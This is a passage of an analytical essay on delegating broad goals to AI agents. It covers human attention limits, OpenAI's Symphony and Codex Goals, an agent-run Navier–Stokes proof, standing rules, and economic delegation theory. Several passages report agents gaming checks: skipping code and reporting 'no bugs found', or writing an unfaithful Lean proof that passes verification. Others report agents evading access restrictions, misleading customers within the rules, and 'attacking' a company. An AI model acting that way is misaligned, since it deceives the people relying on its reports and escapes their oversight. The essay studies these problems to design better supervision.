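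Competition might supply that step. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that firms, governments and cultural institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. As AI becomes a cheaper substitute, an organisation that keeps people in its decisions risks falling behind rivals that do not. Each replacement also makes the organisation less dependent on people, which gives it less reason to serve them. This can happen even if nobody wants it, and one firm cannot prevent it by holding back.

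But firms also lose business to competitors when their agents make expensive mistakes. If a firm's agents keep losing customers' records, the customers will leave, and rivals will have no reason to copy it. The pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe is most worrying when someone other than the firm bears the loss. A firm that does not pay for the damage its agents do will leave that damage out of L, and will hand over goals that a firm paying the full cost would keep.

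### Symphony

In *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, OpenAI engineers Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) describe a case that fits much of this argument. A team decided to have Codex, the company's coding agent, write all of its code. Each engineer opened a few Codex sessions, assigned tasks, reviewed the output, corrected the agents and began again. Most engineers could comfortably manage three to five sessions. With more than that, they forgot which session was doing what, went from window to window putting agents back on track, and got less done. "The agents were fast, but we had a system bottleneck: human attention," the three engineers write.

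A fan-out of three to five means each session took between a fifth and a third of an engineer's attention. The team stopped supervising sessions instead of trying to shorten each interaction. It built Symphony, which connects agents to the ticket board where the team already listed its work.

Symphony gives every open ticket its own agent and workspace. It restarts agents that crash or stall, and it holds back tickets that depend on unfinished work. For example, when the team marked a React upgrade as dependent on a move to Vite (both are tools for building websites), the agents finished the move before starting the upgrade. People write tickets and review results, but they no longer supervise agents as they work. The team's product manager and designer can also file requests, and they get back a review package that includes a video of the new feature in use.

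Each ticket also came to cover more work. For a large migration, an engineer asks an agent to study the code and write a plan. Once the engineer approves the plan, the agent divides it into a tree of smaller tasks. frantic.im's *Building Symphony*, written by the engineer who built the system, describes a migration with more than twenty of these tasks. An engineer who would once have given twenty directions now writes one ticket and approves one plan. Agents also file their own tickets when they notice something else worth fixing, though people evaluate and schedule those tickets.

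Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that on some teams, the number of landed pull requests (proposed changes accepted into the team's program) rose by 500 per cent in the first three weeks, to six times the earlier number. If the engineers worked the same hours as before, each accepted change took at most a sixth as much of their time.

This is a large effect, roughly measured. OpenAI, which sells Codex, counted the changes itself and reports the figure only for "some teams". Pull requests vary in size and value. The engineers also started trying ideas they would previously have skipped, because a failed attempt now took almost no effort, so some of the extra changes may be worth less than the old ones. Three weeks is also too short to find out how hard the new code will be to maintain.

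Most of these tickets, such as "Upgrade React", are directions rather than broad goals. Moving to the ticket board mainly meant giving agents larger directions and leaving them alone while they carried them out. Planning a migration comes closer to a broad goal because the agent chooses the smaller tasks, but an engineer looks at the plan before work starts.

The team later went further. Early versions of Symphony asked an agent only to implement a task, and Kotliarskyi and colleagues found this too restrictive for what the models could do. They gave the agents tools to read test logs and respond to reviewers' comments, and moved from fixed steps to objectives, "much like a good manager would assign a goal to a direct report". They say they made this change because the models had become more capable. Scarce attention explains why the engineers stopped sitting with the agents, but they gave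 the agents objectives because of the agents' ability (q in the example).

In the process, the engineers lost the ability to correct an agent during a run, and sometimes the result "completely missed the mark". They responded by improving the tests, the documentation and the agents' instructions so that the next agent would do better. Symphony's builder thinks this is the right place to put the effort, and compares steering individual sessions to micromanagement, which he says does not work at scale. He still intervenes if an agent goes badly wrong because the ticket was too vague. He rewrites the ticket and moves it to a "Rework" column, which tells Codex to start again and avoid its earlier approach.

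Engineers still work directly with Codex on ambiguous problems and tasks that need strong judgement, while Symphony handles most of the routine implementation. This counts against the claim that scarce attention alone makes people hand over goals, because the work the engineers kept takes the most attention and should have been among the first things they handed over.

It also looks like the reverse of Prendergast's prediction that principals delegate in uncertain settings. The two are consistent if there are two kinds of uncertainty. Sometimes the facts are unclear, such as which part of a program causes a fault, and an agent can find out by looking. In other cases, people do not yet know what they want and work it out by reacting to partial results. Prendergast's worker has the missing information, but an agent with an ambiguous ticket often does not, because nobody has it yet.

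The loss from failure also matters. Kotliarskyi and colleagues say that Symphony made it much easier to start ambiguous work, as long as they could throw away the result. The builder's example is a ticket asking what would happen if the team rewrote its whole server in another programming language. The team can give that question to an agent, even if q is low, because L is close to zero. When the team needs a result it can use, an engineer works with the agent.

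The builder also tried something close to an open-ended goal. He set up a simple to-do app without the tests and documentation that his team's own project had. In a ticket called "Manage This Project", he told an agent to check the board regularly and file requests for new features in an infinite loop, and other agents then built them. He describes the result as total chaos, with agents breaking each other's work and getting stuck resolving conflicts between their changes. He blames the missing engineering setup rather than the goal, and he wanted to test whether Symphony could handle the load, which it did. The test is therefore weak evidence that open-ended goals fail, but it is the only such test in either account, and nobody on the team seems to have adopted an open-ended goal for real work.

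### Ten thousand agents and one problem

Symphony's engineers still had to design the system the agents worked in. Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, had long expected that people would have to do this everywhere. He thought they would divide work among agents much as they would build a company, and that learning how would take years. In October 2026, he wrote in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that he had been wrong.

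Mollick now thinks that organising work is one more thing AI can learn. He connects this to the "bitter lesson", AI researchers' repeated finding that better learning and more computing power beat hand-designed rules. In one trial, he asked Codex to brainstorm ideas for a post and choose one, and it started three agents. When he sketched three teams in a few sentences, it started thirteen agents.

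Mollick's explanation is that much of management makes up for human limitations. Employees have aims of their own, keep information to themselves and take time to talk to one another. He thinks agents have far fewer of these problems among themselves, but that conflicts of interest increasingly arise between agents and the people who run them. He gives as an example the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face in July 2026.

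His main evidence is a mathematics run reported in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for an answer. OpenAI announced that its agents had found a flow that does break down. The group that found it had around 10,000 agents working at once and reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started.

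In those 88 hours, the agents working on the problem exchanged 2.7 million messages, or more than eight a second. A person reading one message every ten seconds would need 7,500 hours to read them all. Nobody could have directed this work by picking each agent's next task, however good the tools were. A principal who wanted 10,000 agents on one problem had to let them decide most of what to do.

OpenAI's staff still directed the work at a higher level. They chose the problems and assigned some groups to look for a proof that flows stay smooth and others to look for a proof that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier, related problem about fluids without viscosity in around 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later, the staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the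 others, including the group that succeeded. "Our role was like a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups," the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts told The New York Times, in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

Mollick calls this structure remarkably thin, and it was thin compared with the number of agents. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) puts more weight on the human part, pointing out that the paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together. On either reading, people directed groups of agents instead of individual agents, and gave those groups a broad goal.

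The goal was also unusually easy to hand over. It had a clear end point, a proof, and failed attempts wasted computing power but harmed nobody. Only one attempt had to succeed, so each agent could be wrong nearly all the time. In most work, someone has to deal with the consequences of wrong answers. The run supports Mollick's change of mind by showing that agents can organise themselves on a very large scale around a goal of this kind. It is weaker evidence that they can do so for goals such as running a sales department, where progress is hard to judge and mistakes affect customers.

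Checking the result has taken much longer than finding it. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to produce and verify a version of the agents' proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. But Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean proof and the written one do not match. In one place, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code proves a weaker bound that needs five. Elsewhere the two use substantially different arguments. They conclude that the Lean check supports the theorem but not the written reasoning, which needs the same review as any other proof. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

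They reproduced the problem on a small scale by giving a chatbot a faulty proof of a true statement about a polynomial and asking it to write that argument in Lean, with code that would pass the check. The chatbot wrote a different, correct proof instead. Its code passed the computer's check at the expense of faithfulness to the original argument, which only a reader could judge.

The mismatch is probably not fatal. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported in November that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" but that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require a solution to have been in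 print for two years and to have won general acceptance, and OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. In December, UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying a BBC report, said that people had not yet verified OpenAI's solution as confidently as a later AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems. Mathematicians were still checking OpenAI's solution three months after the agents finished their 88 hours of work.

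## The case that people can go on directing the work

Few supervisors need 10,000 agents on one problem. A shop that handles refunds or a team that maintains a program has many smaller jobs, many of them similar to past ones. The argument for handing over goals rests on the attention that each choice of task takes, and a supervisor can reduce that attention by settling many cases with one instruction or by having software prepare the choices. A supervisor who cannot keep up with fifty agents can also run fewer.

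### Settling cases before they arrive

A standing rule is a direction with a condition attached. By telling an agent to "refund any unused item that comes back within 30 days, and send me every other request," a person decides in advance what it should do with thousands of parcels. "Keep the cost of refunds down" is a broad goal, because it leaves the agent to decide what to do with each parcel.

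The second half of the refund rule is an example of management by exception, in which a manager sees only the cases that fall outside the routine. The American engineer Frederick Taylor recommended this in *Shop Management* in 1903. He wanted assistants to read the reports first and point out anything unusually good or bad.

A standing rule avoids the loss of flexibility in Simon's sales contract because the supervisor only has to know which facts will matter, not what they will turn out to be. In the three-task example, an employer with time for one choice in ten gets an average yield of 2.2 if the worker follows a fixed default for the rest. If the employer instead writes a rule that picks the valuable task nine times out of ten and refers the tenth case back, the yield is the full 7. Apart from the time it takes to write the rule, the employer uses no more attention than before.

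If the rule picks a wrong task in one case out of twenty and nobody notices, the yield falls to 6.6. A worker who had the goal would need to choose correctly more than 95 per cent of the time to beat that, whereas 40 per cent was enough to beat the default. A supervisor who can write a good rule therefore has little reason to hand over the goal. Such a rule is hard to write for work like Symphony's ambiguous tickets, where people cannot yet say which facts matter.

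The number of exceptions also grows with the amount of work. A rule that covers 90 per cent of 400 daily cases leaves the supervisor with 40 exceptions, which take four hours at six minutes each. With 4,000 cases, the same rule leaves 40 hours of exceptions a day. To get back to four hours, the rule has to cover 99 per cent of cases.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a legal and technical system to deal with this growth. The responsible person writes rules for what an agent may do, which they call "judgment written in advance". A program separate from the agent then checks each act before it happens, and allows it, denies it, forwards it or escalates it to the responsible person. Only escalation takes up the person's time. Blycha and colleagues compare writing these rules to an investor setting in advance the prices at which to buy and sell shares.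 The trades happen later and much faster than the investor could make them, but they still follow the investor's decision.

Under their proposal, the principal also limits how often cases may escalate. If too many do, the system narrows what the agents may do or requires a second person to approve. An overloaded supervisor would therefore slow the agents down, whereas under the previous argument the agents would gain discretion. To improve the rules, software would learn from the person's past decisions. It could block or escalate more acts, but it could not permit anything new. When the person keeps approving the same kind of act, the software could propose a rule change for the person to approve once.

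The main weakness of rules is that they don't address problems their writers failed to foresee. Blycha and colleagues discuss the legal scholar Noam Kolt's example of an agent that makes an online business profitable through dubious practices. The agent could stay under a spending limit and deal only with approved companies while misleading its customers about prices. No exception would reach the supervisor, because the agent had broken no rule. A November 2026 column in The Irish Times describes a related problem, that AI agents tend to go wrong without the crash or error message people expect from other software.

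Blycha and colleagues propose adding a plain-language standard, such as a ban on misleading customers, and having an AI model check each act against it. Doubtful acts would go to a person. This leaves some judgement to the model, but a much narrower judgement than deciding how to run the business. They have not tested the system, and they accept that some harmful acts would get through.

### Calling plays

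Engineers who study supervisory control, in which people oversee automated machines, have a more flexible version of the standing rule. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman described it in 2007 in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, comparing it to a sports team's playbook. A coach can instruct a whole team in a few words by calling a play, because the players have already learned what the play involves.

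An operator of several drones might likewise call a play for watching a building, and the software would fill in the routes and timing. The operator can also specify some or all of these details when needed. In Miller and Parasuraman's view, specifying more takes more of the operator's effort but makes the machines easier to predict.

The largest test of the idea took place in November 2021, before today's AI agents existed. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on a military exercise at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, where a single commander ran a fleet of small drones and ground vehicles using a virtual-reality headset. The vehicles searched a mock town for hazards, intelligence and a target.

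The team wrote a mission plan in phases beforehand. During the mission, the commander started each phase and could call "tactics", which work like plays. For instance, after the commander chose a tactic and a building, software found nearby vehicles with suitable cameras and sent them there. The vehicles planned their own routes, and one could take over from another whose battery was running low. On 16 November, the commander started a plan with eight tactics for a fleet of 91 real vehicles. In the first 35 minutes, 74 of them set out, many more than once. After the team added 30 simulated vehicles, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles.

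These tactics are directions in the sense used here, because a person chose which building to search and what to look for, though the vehicles could choose how to reach it. The exercise therefore shows that a person can direct about a hundred machines without giving them broad goals.

The commanders were rarely overloaded. During twelve shifts, Adams and colleagues recorded signs of strain such as heart rate, breathing and speech, and used an algorithm to estimate the commander's workload from them every five seconds. Of 12,181 estimates, 377, or 3.1 per cent, were above the threshold for overload. The longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds, when technical faults kept a commander's instructions from reaching the vehicles.

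Workload rose when the commanders had to manage details. Blocked vehicles usually freed themselves if the commander waited. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the commander stepped in early to keep the fleet moving, so 16 per cent of the workload estimates during the visit showed overload, compared with under 5 per cent afterwards. The other commander recalled feeling "red lined" when having to keep picking vehicles by hand. On one shift, the software was assigning real and simulated drones indiscriminately, and the commander had to make sure only simulated ones launched, because a mistake could have endangered staff on the ground.

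That incident is the best objection to plays. They save attention as long as the supervisor trusts the software to fill in the details, but the saving disappears when a mistake could do serious harm. Dangerous moments may still be rare enough for a person to handle individually, as they largely were at Fort Campbell.

The study is better evidence about plays than about ordinary supervisors. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had practised with it for hours a week. Colleagues changed the batteries and watched for accidents. The headset had no eye tracker, so the estimates relied on an older model for visual workload, which was probably an important part of the job. The algorithm measured strain, which is weak evidence of whether the commander would have noticed a vehicle doing the wrong thing.

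Plays also require work that repeats. Drone delivery is an obvious candidate. In *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams told Oregon State University that drone delivery makes business sense at scale but will need a single person to be responsible. Much office work also repeats, but nobody has a playbook for a company's first attempt to enter a new market.

### Letting software prepare the choices

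For work without an established procedure, software could draft a plan and a person could decide whether to use it. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, based his picture of advanced AI on this kind of arrangement in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thought advanced AI could consist of many services, each of which would carry out a bounded task and then stop, and he called this Comprehensive AI Services. Many people had instead expected AI to develop into a single powerful agent with long-term goals of its own.

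Planning would be one of the services. A city that wanted a new tram line, for example, could ask several systems for plans and ask others to look for faults in them. Other services would start carrying out a plan only after people had chosen it. The planning systems would have a good deal of freedom, but they would produce only proposals.

Choosing a plan amounts to giving many directions at once. If a plan has twenty tasks and each would take six minutes to specify, directing them individually takes two hours, while reading three rival plans at ten minutes each takes half an hour. The supervisor can therefore direct four times as much work per minute by choosing among plans, provided that ten minutes is enough to understand each one.

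Tomašev and colleagues give a more detailed version for AI agents. Software would draft several ways to split up a job, match each one to the available agents, and estimate its cost, duration and chance of success. It would save the rejected versions in case circumstances changed. It would keep splitting any part that was too hard to check until a test or formal proof could check every piece.

But in their framework, either a person or another AI agent may choose among the plans. They distinguish narrow tasks with strict specifications from open-ended delegation, where an agent may break up an objective and pursue subgoals. An agent's job may even be to find tasks and assign them to others, which they call "delegating the act of delegation itself". A person who tells a supervising agent to increase sales, and leaves it to direct fifty other agents, has given that agent a broad goal, even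 if each of the fifty receives a precise instruction.

The reply to this objection is that a person can still choose the plan before the other agents start. That choice gives the person little control if the supervising agent offers three versions of the same idea. Drexler's separate critic systems would help, since a system that did not draft the plan is more likely to point out its omissions.

Plans also change once work begins. If each of twenty tasks has a one-in-ten chance of forcing a change to the plan, the plan will go through unchanged only about 12 per cent of the time and will need two changes on average. If the person spends ten minutes on each change, the total rises from 30 minutes to 50, still well under two hours. Tomašev and colleagues would reduce that time by letting software reassign a failed task when its effects are reversible. They would stop the work or call a person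 when an important failure is irreversible. Approving a plan is therefore a good substitute for directing each task if the plan holds up reasonably well. In exploratory work, where every result suggests a new plan, most of the saving would disappear.

### Supervisors above supervisors

Supervising agents can also watch work that is already under way. Tomašev and colleagues describe a chain in which agent A gives work to B, and B gives part of it to C. A may be unable to watch C directly, so B reports on C and A checks whether B is a competent supervisor. A person at the top would then have only one agent to watch, however many worked below it. Blycha and colleagues propose a similar structure, in which the responsible person has one reporting line to an orchestrating agent. Each agent below the orchestrator would get its permissions from the agent above it and could not exceed them.

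This works better when the layers make different mistakes. If two supervising agents each catch 90 per cent of serious faults, and their misses are unrelated, one fault in a hundred gets past both. If the second misses everything the first misses, one in ten still gets through, so the second adds nothing. Blycha and colleagues suggest running the supervising software on a different model from the agents it watches. They base this on research by Panickssery and others in which language models recognised their own outputs and scored them more favourably than those of other models.

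Misunderstandings can also pass down the chain. If the person's request was ambiguous, B may guess at its meaning and pass the guess to C, which has even less reason to question it. Tomašev and colleagues use "zone of indifference", a term related to Simon's "zone of acceptance", for the instructions a worker follows without thinking them over. They want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person to confirm them, but this sends some questions back to the person whose attention the chain was supposed to save.

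A person can be at the top of all these layers without directing the work. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) argues that giving commands stops working once agents run continuously for hours or days. Supervisors would instead decide which agents to watch and when to step in, and the agents would need rules for when to stop and ask. He expects automated supervisors to help when there are too many agents for people to watch. Because Foster defines an agent as something that pursues a goal, supervisors would be dividing their attention among agents that already have goals. This plan could keep people in charge, but they would no longer pick the tasks.

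### Running fewer agents

The simplest response to having too many agents is to run fewer of them. Brian Elliott, a former executive at companies including Google and Slack, told The Irish Times that he had heard people recommend that engineers run ten agents at once, but that he has learned to stop at two or three. Julien Danjou, who runs a company, uses between five and twenty on a busy day but can manage only about half a dozen well. He writes in *The Human Is the New Bottleneck* that with more than that, he forgets what an agent was doing and approves emails he has not really read. For work that needs careful thought, he sometimes deliberately runs only one.

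A survey points the same way as these two people's habits. In March 2026, Julie Bedard and colleagues, mostly from the Boston Consulting Group, wrote in Harvard Business Review about "AI brain fry", mental fatigue from using or overseeing more AI than a person can cope with. They surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies, and 14 per cent of those who used AI reported it. People who used two or three AI tools at once rated their own productivity higher than people who used one, but the ratings dropped among those who used four or more. The survey suggests that there is a limit, but it is weak evidence for any particular one because it counted tools rather than agents and relied on people's own judgements.

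A rough calculation shows why stopping early may reduce output only a little. Suppose, as before, that agents work at ten times human speed and each direction takes six minutes, and that every agent after the first adds half a minute to each direction. The table shows the number of tasks done per hour, by how long each would take a person.

| Agents running | One-hour tasks done per hour | Nine-hour tasks done per hour |
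|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 4.8 |
| 7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

Output peaks at two agents when tasks are short and at seven when they are long. The half-minute is a guess, and a larger figure would lower the best number of agents. But the pattern matches Danjou's experience. He can leave an agent on a big mechanical job for hours with almost no attention from him, while design and exploration need a decision from him every couple of minutes.

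Seven agents with nine-hour tasks do 60 hours of work for each hour of the supervisor's time. The firm that gave fifty agents a goal got 100 useful hours, so assigning long tasks makes up much of the difference. This comparison leaves out review time and assumes a steady supply of long tasks that take only a few minutes to specify.

The remaining drawback of running fewer agents is that less work gets done. Since an agent costs cents, as Danjou points out, the size of the loss depends on the value of the tasks that nobody starts, and a supervisor who assigns the most valuable tasks first leaves the least valuable ones undone. Suppose such a task is worth $20, an agent left to choose its own work would do it properly three times out of four, and each attempt costs $1. The average gain is then $14 per attempt. If one attempt in a hundred also does $1,400 worth of damage, the average gain falls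 to zero, and the supervisor loses nothing by leaving the agent idle.

Danjou draws the opposite conclusion from the same prices. He thinks it makes sense to run as many agents as he can handle, because they are cheap and his attention is scarce, and he admits that he often runs more. His reasoning is sound when the extra tasks are valuable and failed attempts do no harm. OpenAI's search for a Navier–Stokes proof met both conditions, and a supervisor who insisted on picking every task for seven agents would probably not have found the proof yet.

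## The case that goals will be handed over within fixed limits

A supervisor can let an AI agent choose its own tasks and still set a budget and decide when the work ends. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents chose most of their own tasks, but a proof would end the work. On this view, scarce attention gives people a strong reason to hand over broad goals but only a weak reason to make them open-ended, because setting a limit takes much less attention than picking tasks.

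Suppose a software migration consists of twenty tasks that would take a supervisor two hours to direct one at a time. Describing the finished result might take twenty minutes, and adding a spending limit and a list of permitted files might take another ten. Giving the agent a goal with these limits would save the supervisor an hour and a half, and dropping the limits would save only ten minutes more.

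Those ten minutes can also reduce L, the loss from serious mistakes, which scarcity does not change. In the earlier example, when L fell from 4 to 0.8, a busy supervisor needed the worker to be only 50 per cent accurate instead of 90. A ban on deleting records takes a moment to write and could account for much of that difference.

### Choosing from a restricted set

Economists have a theory of how much freedom a principal should give a worker who knows more but wants something slightly different. In Bengt Holmström's 1977 formulation, the principal chooses a set of permitted actions, and the worker picks one after learning the facts. Simon's zone of acceptance was also a restricted set of actions, but the employer picked from it.

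In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) analysed a general version of the delegation problem in which the principal cannot promise payments that depend on what happens. This model suits AI agents better than Prendergast's theory of pay for results does.

In the standard case, the worker decides how much of something to do, such as how much to spend on a job. The amount the job needs, θ, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the worker learns it. The worker always wants to spend b = 0.2 more than θ. The principal's loss is the square of the gap between the amount spent and θ.

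- **Fixed amount.** The principal's best choice is 0.5, the average need. The average loss is 1/12, or 0.083.
- **Full freedom.** The worker overspends by 0.2 every time, so the loss is 0.2², or 0.040.
- **Freedom up to a cap of 0.8.** When the job needs 0.6 or less, the worker still overspends by 0.2, which contributes 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 to the average loss. When it needs more, the worker spends exactly 0.8. That is too much for some of these jobs and too little for others, and contributes 0.005. The total is about 0.029.

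Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give the rule for finding the best cap. Let θ̂ be the need at which the worker first reaches the cap, so that the cap is θ̂ + b. The best cap equals the average need of all the jobs at or above that point:

θ̂ + b = E[θ | θ ≥ θ̂].

The average need above θ̂ is (1 + θ̂)/2, so θ̂ = 1 − 2b. With b at 0.2, θ̂ is 0.6 and the cap is 0.8. The next table applies the rule to other values of b. The loss from fixing the amount is 0.083 in every row.

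| Worker's bias (b) | Best cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

A more biased worker should get less discretion. The cap hardly matters when the bias b is 0.1, but at 0.3 full discretion is worse than fixing the amount, while capped discretion is still clearly better. A principal can therefore give some discretion to a worker who could not be trusted with full discretion.

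The cap also saves attention. To set it, the principal has to know the worker's bias and how much needs vary, but nothing about any particular job. A principal who instead investigated some jobs personally, got each of those exactly right and spent 0.5 on the rest would have to investigate about 65 per cent of the jobs to do as well as the cap.

This saving depends on leaving the cap alone. The worker reaches it on 40 per cent of jobs. If the worker asked for more money each time, and the supervisor spent six minutes on each request, a hundred jobs would take four hours of the supervisor's time. The standard theory avoids this problem by assuming that the principal can commit to a limit in advance. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) instead studies a long-lived principal who deals with a series of short-lived workers and keeps a promise only when it is worthwhile. When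 the bias is small, freedom up to a cap is still the best arrangement for almost any pattern of needs. A supervisor who starts a new agent for each job is in a similar position.

A simple cap is not always best. If the worker's bias changes sharply with the facts, the principal may do better to permit only two actions, as Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano showed in 1991. Ball and Gao consider a worker who has to make an effort to learn the facts, and who may settle for a safe guess instead. The principal can discourage this by prohibiting the action that an uninformed worker would choose, while permitting others on either side of it.

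### How a Codex Goal runs

OpenAI has built a similar arrangement into Codex with a feature called Goals. The feature appeared on 30 April 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*). The Japanese technology publication gihyo.jp (2026) reports that OpenAI made it generally available on 21 May, and quotes the company as saying that Codex will keep working towards a goal "even across hours or days".

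After an ordinary prompt, Codex does what the user asked, reports the result and waits. After a Goal, it checks the result against the desired outcome and carries on if there is more to do. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* explains this with the example of a slow online checkout. A strong Goal, in OpenAI's view, usually has six parts:

| Part | Checkout example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 95 per cent of requests take less than 120 milliseconds |
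| Evidence | The checkout benchmark, a standard speed test |
| Constraints | The tests for correct behaviour still pass |
| Boundaries | Codex uses only the checkout service, the benchmark's files and related tests |
| Choice of next step | After each attempt, Codex records the change, the result and the best next experiment |
| What to do when blocked | Codex stops and reports what it tried, what it found and what it needs |

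The user writes this as a short paragraph after the command "/goal". The text is both the first instruction and the standard for deciding whether the work is complete, as OpenAI's *Prompting* explains. The run then goes as follows:

1. Codex works for one turn. It might read the code, change part of it and run the benchmark.
2. When the turn ends, the software checks that the Goal is still active and within its budget, that no other work is pending and that the user has not sent a new message. If so, it can start another turn and remind Codex of the objective.
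3. Codex compares the objective with the evidence. If the time has fallen from 180 milliseconds to 135, the work is unfinished. It is also unfinished if the time is below 120 but a correctness test fails.
4. Codex either chooses another step or marks the Goal complete.

The budget is a number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. When the budget runs out, Codex should stop substantive work, summarise its progress and any obstacles, and suggest a next step. The Goal is then "budget-limited", a separate state from active, paused or complete.

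Codex may start a Goal, and it may mark one complete if the evidence supports that. Only the user or the system can pause it, resume it, clear it or declare the budget spent. An interruption pauses the Goal. If Codex finishes an automatic turn without using any tools, the system holds back the next one to keep the agent from looping.

In delegation theory's terms, the budget is the cap, and the boundaries remove other actions from the permitted set, leaving Codex to choose from the rest. The end condition is the least secure limit because Codex itself judges whether it has been met. Vaughan (2026), in *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem*, warns that the longer an agent runs unsupervised, the harder its work is to verify. A benchmark makes a mistaken judgement less likely, but only about the things it measures.

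### Work with a finish line

OpenAI recommends Goals for work with a clear finish line but an uncertain route. Its examples include migrations, tests that fail only sometimes, and large reorganisations of a program. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* says a Goal should be "bigger than one prompt but smaller than an open-ended backlog", and tells users to treat it as a background task they don't need to monitor. The company advises against a Goal when the finish line is vague, as in "Make this better".

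A goal can have a clear end point even when success is uncertain. In one of OpenAI's examples, Codex tried to reproduce a finance paper on using neural networks to limit trading losses. An exact replay was impossible because the paper did not include the original random seeds or trained models. Codex's Goal was to write a report that separated what it had reproduced, what it had approximated and what remained blocked. It could complete that report without an exact replay.

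Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) supports the advice from experience. Trail of Bits is a security firm that works with OpenAI to find and fix bugs in open-source software, so it is not a neutral source, but it describes failures as well as successes. One of its worst prompts was "find bugs in [X]". Codex could not tell when it was done, so it kept running and reported bugs that didn't matter in practice.

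A goal could also be too narrow. Codex found nothing when the engineers gave it the exact cause of a known bug and asked for similar ones. When they instead described the type of bug in one sentence, it found many, and the firm reported nine of them. The engineers concluded that they should define the outcome carefully and say almost nothing about the method.

They also had to keep Codex from giving easy answers. It sometimes reported "no bugs found" and tended to skip parts of a program even when told to read everything. So they stopped accepting "no bugs found" as an end point and built a tool that records which lines Codex has read. This is close to Ball and Gao's remedy for a worker who would rather guess than investigate.

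Some of this effort carries over from one job to the next. Almost every goal Trail of Bits sets refers to a threat model, a file describing which attacks count as realistic. The company also has Codex draft the goals and look for ways a future agent might cut corners. But the engineers keep finding new shortcuts and excluding them from the next version, so the limits need continuing attention, though much less than directing every step would.

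### What written limits leave out

The engineers could exclude a shortcut only after someone, or Codex itself, had thought of it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why this problem cannot be fully solved. People who write contracts cannot imagine every circumstance, and it costs too much to work through all the ones they can. Some things that matter are also impossible to describe precisely or to prove in court. The paper argues that objectives for AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons, and that designers should expect these gaps however careful they are.

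Their main example is a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase of water is later put in its path, the robot knocks the vase over, because its reward depends only on the boxes it moves. A person whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase. She knows she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and she would probably feel ashamed. Her contract has implied terms, which she fills in from the laws and customs around her.

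A general instruction to disturb as little as possible would not replace those terms. The boxes might contain medical equipment for badly injured patients, in which case nobody would care about the vase, or the vase might be sacred to those same patients. The right choice depends on what the people concerned would condemn, which no short rule can specify.

This is a serious objection to relying on a budget and a list of constraints. An agent could meet the checkout Goal with code that no colleague can understand, or by using servers that cost twice as much. Neither the benchmark nor the correctness tests would detect either problem.

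Stricter measurement can make the overall result worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Holmström and Paul Milgrom's point that paying teachers by test scores would encourage them to neglect skills the tests do not measure. For the same reason, a target of 150 milliseconds might produce a better checkout than one of 120. Trail of Bits had a related problem when it told an agent both to find bugs and to cover the whole program. The agent did one much better than the other. The firm had to assign separate parts of the program to separate agents and add one open-ended session to explore the rest.

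Part of the answer is to list what an agent may use instead of what it must avoid. The checkout Goal permits changes only to certain files. If the agent has no access to anything else, it cannot edit the customer database, even if nobody thought to forbid it. This prevents many unforeseen actions, but not harmful changes to the permitted files. It also fails if the agent gets around the restriction, as has sometimes happened.

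Agents may also fill some gaps themselves. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought AI would have to learn to predict what a community would condemn. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, and most could probably say that a person carrying boxes should avoid a vase. Noticing the vase in the middle of a long job is harder. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, cite research in which language models did well on neatly presented ethical cases but struggled to pick out the morally relevant facts when these were mixed in with many others.

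### Giving the agent reasons in advance

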